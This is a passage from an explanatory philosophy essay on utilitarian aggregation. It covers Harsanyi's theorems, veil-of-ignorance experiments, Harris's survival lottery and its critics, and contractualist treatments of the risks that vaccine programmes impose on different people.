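Moving a term from each side to the other shows that going from 3 to 7 adds the same amount for Ann as for Ben. Since this holds for any two levels, we can use one utility function for both and add their utilities without weights.

Harsanyi thought that people who doubt we can compare different people's gains cannot avoid making such comparisons. A planner who meets the three conditions acts as if she had put everyone's gains on a common scale, just as a rational gambler acts as if he had put a probability on every horse. This gives planners a reason to think about how they weight each person's gains, but it doesn't show which weights are correct.

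Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, set each person's worst alternative at 0 and best at 1 and add the results, which fixes the weights without measuring anybody's feelings. They prove that one set of conditions leads to a scale based on the options now available, and a slightly different set to a scale based on every option possible in that setting.

Which options set the ends of the scales can determine whether a child lives. In an example they take from the economist David Pearce, a planner chooses for five kindergarten children. Under option x, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If only x and y set the ends of the scales, x scores 4 points and y scores 1. If the scales also cover possible options in which one of the other children dies, one extra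 toy adds almost nothing to a child's score, and y scores nearly 5 points against 4 for x.

A classical utilitarian will prefer the wider scale but still object that it gives Ann's full range, from her worst outcome to her best, the same weight as Ben's, even if Ann feels everything more faintly.

### Choosing with an equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi had already argued for the sum in another way in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953). He took moral judgments to be impartial, and he modelled impartiality as the choice an observer would make between two social situations if he had an equal chance of being put in the place of each person in them. In a footnote to the 1955 paper, he added that the observer also takes on each person's attitudes and tastes, so that someone who hates opera doesn't judge an opera lover's life by his own preferences.

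If the observer is rational in the sense of expected utility theory, and there are n people, the value of a situation to the observer is:

(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

With a fixed number of people, the situation with the highest average also has the highest sum. If the numbers differ, one situation can have the higher average and another the higher sum. An observer who was certain to be somebody would rather join 1,000 people with 10 units each than 1,500 people with 8 units each, whereas Sidgwick preferred the larger population, which has the higher sum.

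The observer has to decide whether it is better to be Ann with an apple or Ben with a strawberry, so this argument relies on comparisons between people from the start. It is also open to Rawls's objection that it ignores the separateness of persons, because it treats different people's lives as if they were possible outcomes for one gambler. Rawls also used a veil of ignorance, but he refused to let the person behind it assume equal chances.

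This objection does not apply to the aggregation theorem, because the theorem does not require anyone to imagine being someone else. McCarthy concludes in *Probability in Ethics* that the theorem makes the veil unnecessary.

### Caution about totals against everyone's prospects

Both of Harsanyi's arguments favour programme B in the vaccine example. Without a programme, each of the million people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying of the disease. Under programme A, 100 people die, so each person's risk is 1 in 10,000. Under programme B, an average of 80 people die, so each person's risk is 1 in 12,500.

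In this simplified example, each person either lives or dies, so anyone who wants to live prefers B, however cautious they are. This includes people who follow Buchak's theory in their own affairs, because a higher chance of the better of two outcomes is also an improvement under that theory. B is therefore better for each person, and by ex ante Pareto it is better overall. A planner who maximizes the expected square root of lives saved chooses A, even though each of the million people she is choosing for has reason to reject it.

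The example assumes that nobody's life goes worse because many other people die at once. If a thousand deaths in one season would ruin a town and a hundred would not, the survivors would lose well-being. A utilitarian counts that loss in their prospects, and a large enough loss could make A better without any special caution.

The conflict doesn't depend on the particular numbers. It also arises with a programme that is certain to save 920 people, though nobody knows which ones. Each person's risk is the same as under B, so the two programmes are equally good by ex ante Pareto. The same reasoning made the joint toss and the split toss equally good in the proof. A planner who is even slightly risk-averse about the total number saved prefers the certain 920, because she cares whether people live or die together. If she also obeys expected utility theory, the theorem implies that she must reject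 ex ante Pareto.

A planner who violates the condition only slightly is still close to a utilitarian. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, supposes that when one option is at least as good as another for everyone, the planner may still rank it lower, but by at most ε on her own utility scale. Her utilities are then always within ε/2 of some weighted sum of individual utilities. When ε is zero, this is Harsanyi's theorem.

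For the planner who takes the square root of lives saved, the worst violation comes from comparing a 25 percent chance of saving all 1,000 people with saving 250 at random for certain. Everyone has the same chance of living in both cases, but she scores them at about 7.9 and 15.8. The difference, about 7.9, is ε. Her utilities therefore stay within about 4 points of a weighted sum, which is still a large departure on a scale from 0 to about 31.6. A planner who nearly respects everyone's prospects must have utilities close to a weighted sum. This result doesn't apply to planners who follow Buchak's theory, because Nascimento keeps expected utility theory for the overall ranking.

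### Reasons for giving up ex ante Pareto

People who care about equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the condition. Suppose a coin toss will give either Ann or Ben 100 units of well-being and leave the other with 0, and the alternative is 49 units each for certain. If we rank each person's prospects by expected well-being, the toss is better for both of them, because each expects 50 units rather than 49. But an egalitarian who thinks that 49 each is better than 100 and 0 knows before the toss that she will regret choosing it, whichever way the coin falls.

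Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve developed this thought by arguing that if you would choose the same option whatever you learned about the outcome, you should choose it now. Greaves cites their argument among the main objections to ex ante Pareto.

Whatever its force for egalitarians, this argument does not help the planner who picks programme A out of caution. She would choose B if she knew that it would work, and A if she knew that B would fail.

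Another objection arises when people's beliefs differ. Suppose Ann is 90 percent sure that it will rain tomorrow, and Ben is 90 percent sure that it won't. They consider a bet in which the winner gains 10 units of well-being and the loser loses 12. Given their own beliefs, each can expect to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 12 = 7.8 units. If we judge each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs, ex ante Pareto favours the bet, although the bet is certain to lower total well-being by 2 units.

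McCarthy calls this kind of result an apparent pathology. Greaves reports Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont's diagnosis that we should defer to people about their tastes but need not defer to them about the facts. Peitler and Schlag add that in the 1990s Mongin proved that when people differ in both their probabilities and their tastes, the overall ranking cannot in general respect ex ante Pareto and also maximize expected utility with its own probabilities.

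This is a good reason to restrict the condition to cases where everyone's prospects depend on the same probabilities, as in the vaccine example, where the figure of 0.92 applies to everybody.

The cautious planner can still say that 1,000 deaths would be a catastrophe and that she is responsible for avoiding it. A classical utilitarian will ask for whose sake she is avoiding it, since B gives each person a better chance and the catastrophe is bad only because of what happens to people. That seems a strong reply, but it is a moral claim about chances that none of the four claims of classical utilitarianism implies.

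Someone who rejects ex ante Pareto may still have to accept that overall value is a sum of individual utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe a third theorem, which the economist Marcus Fleming published in 1952 and Harsanyi endorsed. It reaches this conclusion without using probability. Its main condition is that when two outcomes differ only in their effects on two people, everyone else's situation does not affect which outcome is better. The theorem also requires at least three people and some more technical assumptions. Utility here measures how much a change in one person's life matters morally compared with changes in other people's lives, so the theorem leaves open how utility relates to well-being.

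### Sen and Weymark's objection

The same question arises for the aggregation theorem. Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had shown only that we should add utilities based on gambles, whereas utilitarians want to add well-being.

Suppose that each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Then 25 units of well-being for certain are as good for Ann as a coin toss between 100 and 0, because √25 = 5 and ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. If Ann and Ben have 25 units each, Harsanyi's sum is 5 + 5 = 10. If Ann has 100 and Ben has 0, it is 10 + 0 = 10, so the two outcomes are equally good by his measure. But total well-being is 50 in the first outcome and 100 in the second, so a classical utilitarian thinks the second is far better.

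With 26 units each, the equal outcome even has the larger sum of utilities. This is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. It satisfies universality and all three of Harsanyi's conditions.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept the objection but point out that the theorem still ties the right attitude to risk in one person's life to the right attitude to inequality between people. If 25 for certain is as good for Ann as a coin toss between 100 and 0, then giving two people 25 each must be as good as giving one 100 and the other 0. If it takes 50 for certain to match the toss, we get classical utilitarianism. The utilitarian therefore has to defend what the philosopher John Broome named Bernoulli's hypothesis, that a prospect is better for someone exactly when it offers more expected well-being.

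Broome himself finds this implausible at first sight, because it makes an even chance of doubling your whole well-being or losing it all just as good as keeping what you have.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence of risk neutrality. Universality requires everyone to have the same curve. If Ann's curve were a square root and Ben's a straight line, going from 0 to 25 would be worth as much as going from 25 to 100 for Ann, but only a third as much for Ben. No weights could then make equal gains count equally. So the same attitude to risk must be right for everyone, and neutrality stands out among the attitudes people might share because it is symmetrical. This is a weak reason, since a shared preference for safety would be just as unanimous. It is also hard to believe that everyone must share one attitude, and a critic could take this as a reason to doubt ex ante Pareto.

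### Greaves's reply

Greaves questions whether a separate scale of well-being ever existed for utility to differ from. Before decision theory, people could often tell which of two lives was better for the person living it, but they had no settled meaning for the claim that one life was better by twice as much as another.

She compares this to moving boxes in a warehouse. You can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which one fits through the door, but a box "twice the size" of another could have twice the height, twice the area of each face or twice the volume. On her view, "well-being" was similarly indeterminate between several scales. Harsanyi chose the scale based on gambles and asked whether utilitarianism is true when well-being is measured on that scale.

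On that scale, Sen and Weymark's numbers cannot arise. If Ann's middling life is exactly as good for her as a coin toss between the best life and the worst, it lies halfway between them and should score 50 instead of 25. Two such lives then total 100, the same as one life at 100 and one at 0, so the sum of utilities and the sum of well-being match.

Sen held that we know the sizes of these gaps by introspection, without any gambles. Greaves replies that feeling sure we have a definite scale in mind doesn't guarantee that we do. The other candidates each have their own problems. Against Edgeworth's method of counting noticeable steps, McCarthy imagines a wine connoisseur who can tell a great many wines apart. On Edgeworth's count, a coin toss between the best wine and a rough house wine is exactly as good as a toss between the second-best wine and a house wine one step better. The connoisseur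 may well prefer the first toss, because the step at the top means much more to her than the step at the bottom.

The reply works better for intensity than for duration. Sidgwick thought that prolonging a feeling adds to its amount, so a hundred days at a steady pleasant level contain four times as much pleasure as twenty-five such days. We can make that comparison without referring to gambles. If a person is indifferent between twenty-five certain days and a coin toss between a hundred days and none, a classical hedonist can call this person too cautious. Greaves could answer that adding up days is just another way to assign a number to a life, but it is the way the classical utilitarians chose.

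McCarthy thinks it matters little who wins this argument. Once we know which gambles are good for individuals, Harsanyi's conditions determine which distributions are better, whatever we call the result.

Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, openly accepts the change of meaning. He derives a sum from conditions on consistent choice in problems with several stages, and defines a person's welfare as whatever we ought to maximize, on average, when a decision affects only that person. Whether happiness is part of welfare is then a further ethical question. The result has the form of classical utilitarianism but does not support hedonism.

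### Experiments behind the veil

Psychologists have tried the equal-chance idea on ordinary people. In one dilemma from Huang, Greene and Bazerman's *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019), a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth person off a footbridge into its path. Participants in the veil group first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six. They said what they would want for themselves, knowing they would have a 5 in 6 chance of living if the person was pushed and a 1 in 6 chance if not. Then they judged the ordinary version of the dilemma, which was the only version the control group saw. The veil group approved of pushing more often than the control group did.

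The exercise had similar effects on responses to a medical dilemma, a real choice between a more and a less effective charity, and a question about self-driving cars.

Veil-of-ignorance reasoning might make people's answers more utilitarian just by making them calculate or think about everyone involved. Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, connect this reasoning with how easily people can take other people's perspectives. Huang and colleagues tested such explanations in an experiment with 735 people about a car that could swerve to save nine pedestrians at the cost of its passenger. The veil group imagined a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger. The comparison group did the same exercise with a 9 in 10 chance, so they also had to handle probabilities and imagine both positions. The veil group still gave more utilitarian answers afterwards, which suggests that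 having an equal chance of being each person matters.

During an early peak of the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States, the researchers repeated the design with a choice between two patients who needed the last ventilator. A 65-year-old arrived first and a 25-year-old moments later, and either would live to 80 if saved. The table gives the share of participants who found it acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient.

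| Study | Participants | Control group | Veil group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 414 | 53% | 66% |
| Larger repeat | 1,256 | 53% | 61% |

These figures leave out people who failed a comprehension question, which people in the veil group did more often. With everyone included, the larger study gives 53 percent against 61 percent, so the exclusions don't explain the effect. The difference between the groups was largest among participants aged 60 and over. Among them, 33 percent of the control group favoured the younger patient, compared with 62 percent of the veil group, though the study had just 110 participants of that age.

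Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that their findings support consequentialist ethics. The findings do suggest that self-interest explains some resistance to utilitarian answers, but the dilemmas are a poor test of whether summing is better than rival rules. In the footbridge case, someone dies whichever option is chosen, so a rule based only on the worst outcome favours neither. In the ventilator case, the worst outcome is dying at 25, so concern for the worst off favours the younger patient, as summing does.

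The exercise does not always increase support for the greater good, either. In a preregistered experiment with 1,032 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, participants who imagined that they might be in a human challenge experiment, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, supported such experiments less. But they may have pictured themselves only as test subjects, whereas Harsanyi's veil would also give them a chance of being among the people the research would save.

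*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* reports experiments from 2023 that compared the rival principles. People chose a rule for an AI assistant in a group game where some players had better positions than others. The assistant could either help the disadvantaged players or maximize the group's total. Participants who didn't know their own position chose to help the disadvantaged more often than those who knew it.

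The researchers then gave people new positions, so that some would lose out if they stuck to their earlier choice. In three of the studies, the odds of sticking to it were three to nine times as high for those who had chosen behind the veil, though in a fourth there was no clear difference. Harsanyi could say that these players were simply cautious about their own winnings, or that the same winnings mean more to a player who has little.

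## Killing one person drawn by lot to save several

People who imagined having an equal chance of being anyone in the footbridge dilemma became more willing to approve of killing one person to save five. John Harris had already designed a scheme in *The Survival Lottery* (1975) for a whole society to make that trade, by killing people chosen by lot who were in no danger.

### The scheme

Suppose surgeons have perfected organ transplants. One patient, Y, needs a new heart to survive and another, Z, needs new lungs, but the hospital has neither. Most people would say the doctors can do nothing. Y and Z point out that the doctors could save them both by killing one healthy person, A, and transplanting A's organs. They agree that killing the innocent is wrong, but they are innocent too, and they think a rule that protects A and lets them die simply favors lucky people over unlucky ones.

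They don't want doctors to seize passers-by, which would terrify the public and give doctors far too much power. They propose this procedure instead:

1. Everyone receives a number.
2. Doctors first look for organs from people who have died naturally.
3. If there are none, and transplants could save two or more dying patients, the doctors ask a central computer for a donor.
4. The computer picks a suitable person at random, and doctors kill that person and transplant the organs.

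Y and Z would deny the lottery's benefits only to people who brought their illness on themselves, such as heavy smokers with lung cancer. If old people needed most of the organs, programmers could adjust the draw to keep whatever balance of ages the society wanted.

Suppose that in a population of one million, 2,000 people die each year for lack of an organ, and each donor can save four. The lottery kills 500 people and saves 2,000. If everyone is equally likely to need an organ and equally likely to be drawn, each person's yearly risk of dying from organ failure or the lottery falls from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,000. Everyone's prospects improve, so the lottery is better overall by Harsanyi's ex ante Pareto condition, as long as nothing else changes.

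### Harris's answers to the objections

Under the lottery, any letter or knock at the door might be a summons. Harris replies that the chance of a summons might be lower than the chance of dying in a road accident, a risk that worries few people. He grants that officials would still have to seize donors who didn't want to die, and that this would distress everyone who saw it. But deaths for lack of a donor heart distress people too, and the lottery would reduce the number of deaths.

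Another objection is that the lottery kills people, whereas a hospital without one only lets them die. Harris thinks this objection assumes what it needs to prove. Y and Z claim that doctors who refuse them transplants kill them "as sure as shooting", just as a doctor would by refusing a patient ordinary treatment. A critic who thinks they are wrong has to explain why.

Harris (1978), in *Hanink on the Survival Lottery*, quotes J. G. Hanink's suggestion that Y and Z can't have A killed without seeking his death, whereas a doctor can fail to save Y and Z without seeking theirs. In the original article, Y and Z say that they only want A's organs and would gladly take artificial ones. Leiman (1983), in *Therapeutic Homicide*, compares this to a gunslinger who shoots a sheriff through the heart and says he was only practising his aim on it. The comparison is fair, but it won't persuade a classical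 utilitarian, for whom intentions matter only through their effects.

Harris considers self-defence the most promising objection. If I may kill A to save Y and Z, then A may kill me to save two others, but most of us believe that we may resist being killed. Harris finds it odd to invoke self-defence against a scheme that makes everyone safer. He adds that Y and Z have the same right, since if they die, other people live on "over their dead bodies". Leiman seems right to answer that A has attacked nobody, and that drawing his number cannot turn him into an aggressor. Y and Z therefore need the argument that two lives count for more than one, because self-defence does not justify taking A's organs.

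Leiman also objects that A has already won one lottery, the natural one that gave him sound organs. If Y and Z can demand a second because they lost the first, A should be able to demand a third. Two other critics make a similar argument, and Green (1979) replies in *Harris's Modest Proposal* that it leaves out the gain. The second lottery saves a life on balance, while a third would only pass A's death to somebody else.

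Harris's answer to the last objection is weaker, at least for a utilitarian. Z's heart would save Y, and Y's lungs would save Z, so one of them could be killed to save the other, and A could be left alone. Harris replies that the dying would lose something by this, because they will not die anyway once a lottery exists. He adds that drawing only from them treats their lives as worth less than other people's. If critics propose using only patients whom nothing can save, he asks how close to death a person must be to qualify.

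In *Counterintuitive intuitions* (2006), the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q, points out that in the standard example of five patients and one healthy man, drawing lots among the patients leaves as many people alive as killing the healthy man. If the doctor kills him, the five patients live. If the patients draw lots, four of them live and so does he. In the illustration, a dying donor could presumably save three others instead of four, because one of his own organs has failed. One patient in every four would therefore die, 500 in all, the same number as when the computer draws from everybody. As one of Quiggin's readers objected, the patients' tissues might not match, and then only a healthy donor would do. Otherwise a utilitarian should prefer the draw among the dying, since it frightens fewer people and kills no more.

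Harris concludes that utilitarians ought to favour his lottery. Absolutists, who think it always wrong to kill the innocent, cannot reject it on that ground alone, because Y and Z, the dying patients in his example, argue that refusing it also kills innocent people.

### Singer's reply

Singer (1977), in *Utility and the Survival Lottery*, accepts most of this. He argues that it is arbitrary to die because a computer drew your number, but it is also arbitrary to die of kidney disease, and causing one such death to prevent four is not unfair. If worries about rights remain, the scheme could be voluntary. It would then be a kind of mutual benefit society in which only members could receive organs or be drawn, and everyone would know the terms when they joined.

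Singer objects on utilitarian grounds. At present, people who eat too much rich food put their own hearts at risk. A member of the lottery could eat as he liked and get a new heart from someone healthier, without becoming any more likely to be drawn. Careful people would gain nothing from their care, and might even be more likely to be killed, because surgeons would prefer healthy organs to damaged ones. Singer expects the community's health to decline until the scheme causes more deaths than it prevents.

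He gives no figures, but the illustration shows how far the decline would have to go before the lottery stopped saving lives overall. The lottery kills one person for every four who need organs. If the number of patients rises fourfold, to 8,000 a year, it kills 2,000, as many as died without it. If each donor saves only two people, the minimum under Harris's rules, the number of patients only has to double, because 4,000 patients require 2,000 donors.

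Bad habits seem unlikely to cause a fourfold rise in the need for organs, because heart failure is frightening even when a replacement is available, and people cannot control every cause of organ failure. If the need rose by half, the lottery would kill 750 people a year and would still be far better than no lottery. A utilitarian would also have to count the pleasure people get from eating more cake. Singer has identified a real harm, but he needs evidence of how large it is to conclude that utilitarians cannot justify the lottery.

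The exception for self-inflicted illness should prevent the problem, but Singer thinks it unworkable. Smoking contributes to bronchial disease and perhaps heart disease as well as lung cancer, so doctors would have to decide which transplants a smoker forfeits, and after how many cigarettes. Drinking raises the same questions. He adds sugar, eggs, meat, careless driving, coal mining, stressful jobs and dangerous sports, until hardly anyone is blameless. The alternative is to regulate how members live, which he compares to Prohibition, with the Mafia profiting from illegal cake shops.

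Insurers face the same difficulty and reduce it by charging careless drivers more. A lottery could likewise give careless members extra numbers, but their organs are the ones surgeons would least want. Singer adds that people tolerate some waste in a welfare system because it costs them only taxes, and would not tolerate waste that made them more likely to be killed. A draw among the dying does better because it keeps part of the natural penalty for neglecting one's health. In the illustration, anyone whose heart failed would face a 1 in 4 chance of becoming the donor.

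The voluntary version has another weakness, also familiar to insurers. Suppose the healthier half of the population accounts for only 250 of the 2,000 yearly cases but supplies all 500 donors. The lottery then raises a healthy person's yearly risk of death from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000. The healthy would be safer staying out, and the remaining members would have few sound organs to share. If everybody had to take part, deaths in the whole population would still fall from 2,000 to 500. The total supports a compulsory lottery, but ex ante Pareto no longer does, because half the people have worse prospects.

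### Fear, lost trust, abuse and error

The illustration counts only deaths. If each life saved means forty more good years, the lottery's net saving of 1,500 lives is worth 60,000 years. Shared among a million people, that is about 22 days each, so the gain disappears if fear makes everyone's year about 6 percent worse. Fear could have that effect, because a summons from the state may frighten people much more than traffic does, and a utilitarian has to count the fear people actually feel, whether or not it is proportionate to the risk. Harris suggests that perhaps only long education or propaganda could remove people's abhorrence of the lottery.

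In a related example, usually called Transplant, a surgeon secretly kills a patient who came in for a check-up and uses his organs to save five others. Trust in doctors matters most here, because if the secret got out, people would avoid hospitals and some would die of treatable illnesses. The lottery does less of this damage because staying away from doctors doesn't remove anyone's number from the draw. But if the computer chose donors from medical records, people might refuse tests or even damage an organ on purpose.

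Harris himself asks whether the lottery could ever be safe from unscrupulous programmers. A government that can lawfully kill anyone whose number comes up could easily rig the draw to get rid of its opponents, and one government that did so could kill more people than the transplants saved. Even without abuse, if one transplant in four failed, 500 patients would die each year as well as the 500 donors. The gain would then disappear if the need for organs doubled, whereas with no failures the need would have to quadruple.

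These are good reasons for a utilitarian to oppose the lottery in any society we know. Leiman suggests that a utilitarian could think most people are best served by protecting all innocent people from deliberate attack, and a firm rule against killing may do more good than calculating case by case. But each reason depends on how people happen to behave. Even if citizens grew calm and programmers were honest, few critics would withdraw their objection.

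### Removing the side effects

Judith Jarvis Thomson reports in *The Trolley Problem* (1985) that everybody she asked about the surgeon said he may not operate. Supporters of the operation have to specify that nobody will ever find out, that the patients will recover fully and that the surgeon knows all this. Quiggin doubts that intuition is any guide to such a strange case. He suggests that people know it would be a very bad idea to let doctors kill for organs, and keep believing it whatever they are asked to assume.

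Julian Savulescu gives a cleaner example, in which nobody lives in terror or brings the illness on himself, in a 2013 post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics. An epidemic will infect everyone and leave them unconscious. One person in six will recover and the rest will die. While everybody is unconscious, doctors can kill a person who would have recovered by taking all their blood, and use the antibodies to save five others. Nobody can tell beforehand who is immune. Each person has a 1 in 6 chance of living without the extractions and a 5 in 6 chance with them.

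Savulescu would choose extraction, as many people probably would, but he goes too far in concluding that there is no moral difference between killing and letting die. Everyone in the epidemic has the same prospects and the same reason to agree in advance, and one reader suggested asking each person beforehand. Someone could approve of the policy on those grounds, or because the victims are unknown when the choice is made, and still forbid the surgeon to kill the man who came for a check-up.

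We can also remove the side effects from Harris's lottery. Suppose people are calm, programmers are honest, transplants always work, nobody's habits affect the need for organs, and the dying are too ill to be donors. The lottery then causes 500 deaths and prevents 2,000, so a classical utilitarian has to accept it and cannot object that A has a right to his own heart, because in this theory rights matter only for the good they do. The critic has to explain why doctors should allow 2,000 deaths when they could cause 500 instead.

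### The case for a moral difference

The most promising explanation is that people's bodies belong to them. *If This Is My Body* (Woollard 2013) begins with two cases. In both, a poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he gets to hospital quickly. In the first, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped. Bob could stop it with his car but would then reach the hospital too late, so he drives on and Victor dies. In the second, a boulder blocks the only road, and Bob pushes it aside, knowing it will roll down the slope and kill Victor. Bob lives and Victor dies in both cases, yet most people think Bob may drive on but must not push the boulder.

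On Woollard's account, Bob does harm when a fact about his behaviour is part of the sequence of events leading to the harm. When he pushes the boulder, the sequence runs from him to Victor's body. When he drives on, the fact that he does not stop is only a background condition, like the absence of a wall.

If anyone may take my car whenever it would do more good elsewhere, the car is shared rather than mine. Likewise, my body is mine only if my wishes about it count for more than other people's needs. That requires a rule against harming me, to protect my body from intrusion. It also requires some freedom to let harm happen to others, because otherwise their needs would control what I do with my body.

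Warren Quinn had argued along these lines before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports Frances Howard-Snyder's objection that he never explained why the protected rights should be rights against doing harm, rather than some other set. Woollard's idea of intrusion supplies a reason. On this view, taking A's heart in the lottery takes something that is his, whereas leaving A alone takes nothing from Y. This meets Harris's challenge because it explains the difference without just repeating that killing is worse.

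Utilitarians can reply that control over our bodies is valuable because it makes our lives better. If the lottery has no side effects and everyone faces the same risk, it makes each person more likely to stay alive and keep that control. Utilitarians can also ask how many lives it takes to override A's claim. Woollard accepts that others may sometimes override a person's authority over what is his. If four lives are too few and a million are enough, a defender of A's claim has to draw a line between them, and any exact number will look arbitrary.

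### The case against it

In 1975, James Rachels compared two cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels thinks Jones behaves as badly as Smith, and infers that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Scott Hill objects that Jones could choose between killing and letting die, while Smith could not. Someone who finds the boy drowning and decides to kill him instead of letting him die seems worse than either Smith or Jones. Hill points out in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology* that one of these intuitions must be mistaken, so each side has to explain away the other's intuition.

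Even if Smith and Jones are equally bad, the lottery may be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Quinn's reply that killing is harder to justify than letting die, but this doesn't imply that an unjustified killing is worse than an unjustified letting die. Similarly, the police can get permission to enter your home more easily than your neighbours can, but a break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by your neighbours. Smith and Jones have no justification, whereas the lottery's supporters claim to have one.

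Rachels, in *Killing and Starving to Death* (1979), offers a better argument. Killing is wrong mainly because the victim loses a good, his life. Letting someone die when we could save him is wrong for the same reason. If the reasons are the same, neither act is worse in itself. Rachels admits that this holds only if he has overlooked no relevant difference, and Woollard answers that killing also overrides the victim's authority over his body.

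Rachels also tries to explain why people believe that killing is worse than letting die. The well-off can easily avoid killing anyone, but saving everyone they could would require great sacrifice. They are also in some danger of being murdered and in none of starving, so the belief suits them. This plausibly explains attitudes to famine, but not horror at the lottery. People recoil from the lottery even when everyone faces equal risks and it would make them safer.

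A transplant case that Rachels discusses raises a problem for Harris. One patient will die within two hours without a heart, and another within about four without a kidney. Most people think it wrong to kill the second for his heart, but acceptable to wait for the first to die and then use his kidney. Rachels denies that a doctor who waits is letting the first patient die, because no heart is available while the second patient is still using his. By the same reasoning, doctors who leave A alone don't let Y and Z die. Rachels adds in a footnote that someone could adapt Harris's argument to make a strong case for killing the second patient. But whether A's heart is available depends on whether the doctors may take it, which is the point in dispute. So the lottery could be wrong even if killing is no worse than letting die.

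Someone who thinks that people's bodies belong to them could accept Singer's voluntary version, because its members offer their own organs. The hard case is a member who joined to reduce his risk but refuses to be killed when the computer draws his number. On Woollard's view, it is at least arguable that he may still withdraw, since the heart is his. A classical utilitarian would consider only the effects of his refusal, and four people will die if the society lets him withdraw.

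## Deciding who bears a risk

Surgeons in the organ lottery kill people for their hearts and lungs. Governments more often cause deaths as a side effect. A new road or a mass vaccination, for example, will kill a few people, and officials usually know roughly how many.

Suppose the government in the vaccine example finds a third option. Programme C saves all 1,000 people the disease would have killed, but its vaccine kills 20 others. C leaves 20 people dead where programme A leaves 100, so it is worth 980 units against A's 900. Suppose also that C's vaccine spreads from person to person, so nobody can refuse it and the government can't exempt anyone. If people could avoid the vaccine, a utilitarian would protect those at risk from it, and nobody would disagree.

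Doctors might know very little about who the 20 will be, or a great deal:

| Version | Whom the vaccine can kill | Their risk of death under A | Their risk of death under C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Anyone in the million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Risk group | A known group of 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Named | 20 people on a list | 1 in 10,000 | Certain |

For a classical utilitarian, C is better than A by 80 units in every row. By universality, it can't matter in itself whether the vaccine kills people at random or kills a bus driver called Carl. Knowing the names would matter only if it changed how people felt, which it probably would. Twenty people who learned that the government was about to cause their deaths would spend their last weeks in terror. But A leaves five times as many dead, so the terror would have to make each death under C more than five times as bad as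 a death under A for the utilitarian to prefer A.

Many people would accept C when the deaths fall at random but refuse it when they know who will die. In the random version, C cuts everyone's risk to a fifth, which satisfies Harsanyi's ex ante Pareto condition, and the minister can tell each person that C is safer for them. In the risk-group version, C makes 999,000 people safer but multiplies the risk of the other 1,000 by 200. In the named version, the minister would have to tell Carl that other people's gains justify his death.

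### Could anyone reasonably object?

T. M. Scanlon built a moral theory, contractualism, around that conversation in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). According to contractualism, an act is right if it is allowed by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, and their objections can't be added together. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) illustrates this with a choice between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. A utilitarian will let Ann die if there are enough headaches. A contractualist compares Ann's objection with each headache sufferer's, one at a time, and saves Ann however many sufferers there are.

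When nobody knows how a policy will turn out, contractualists have to decide how much weight to give the objection of someone who might be harmed. They could judge by outcomes, so that anyone who dies as a result has an objection with the full weight of a death, however small the risk was. Scanlon held this view at first but, Rüger reports, has since changed it.

In the vaccine example, judging by outcomes favours C. Someone dies under either programme, so the strongest objections are equal, and Scanlon breaks ties by the number of people affected. Judging by outcomes causes trouble when the benefits are smaller than a life. Rüger describes an example by the philosopher Johann Frick in which a virus threatens a million children. One vaccine will save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. Another gives each child, independently, a 99.9 percent chance of surviving unharmed and otherwise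 does nothing, so about 1,000 will die. A dead child has a stronger objection than one with a paralysed leg, so a contractualist who judges by outcomes must choose the first vaccine.

Fried argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that hardly any policy would survive this test. If a flu vaccine kills one person in a million and ten million people take it, about ten will die, and each of them would have rejected the vaccine if they had known they would die. The same is true of a bridge that eases traffic if a worker dies building it. Broome named the result "moral gridlock".

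Some contractualists give a victim's objection its full weight only when it is certain that there will be a victim. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, objects with the example of a coin toss that will harm either one person or another. The rule might forbid the toss because someone is certain to be harmed. But if the coin could land on its edge and harm nobody, the harm is no longer certain and the rule allows the toss. It is hard to believe that such a remote possibility could determine whether the toss is wrong.

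### Judging by chances beforehand

Frick instead measures a person's objection by multiplying the harm by its probability, given what people know when they choose. To defend this, he asks what we would choose if Ann were the only child. Rüger assigns 10 to a healthy life, 8 to life with a paralysed leg and 0 to death. The safe vaccine gives Ann 8 and the risky one gives her an expected 9.99, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the risky one. The same reasoning holds for each of the million children. Even if some of them die, we can still say that we did what was best for each child on the evidence we had.

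James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, also defends judging by chances, and thinks it separates the aggregation that public life needs from the kind that makes utilitarianism objectionable. On this view, officials may rank policies by their total costs and benefits, provided that everyone stands to gain, as judged beforehand, and nobody has a reasonable complaint about the risks they bear.

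C passes this test in the random version, where the largest objection is to a 1 in 10,000 risk under A. It fails in the named version because Carl and the other 19 can object to certain death under C, while the strongest objection to A is to a 1 in 10,000 risk. Frick's method also rejects C in the risk-group version, since a 1 in 50 risk is far worse than 1 in 10,000.

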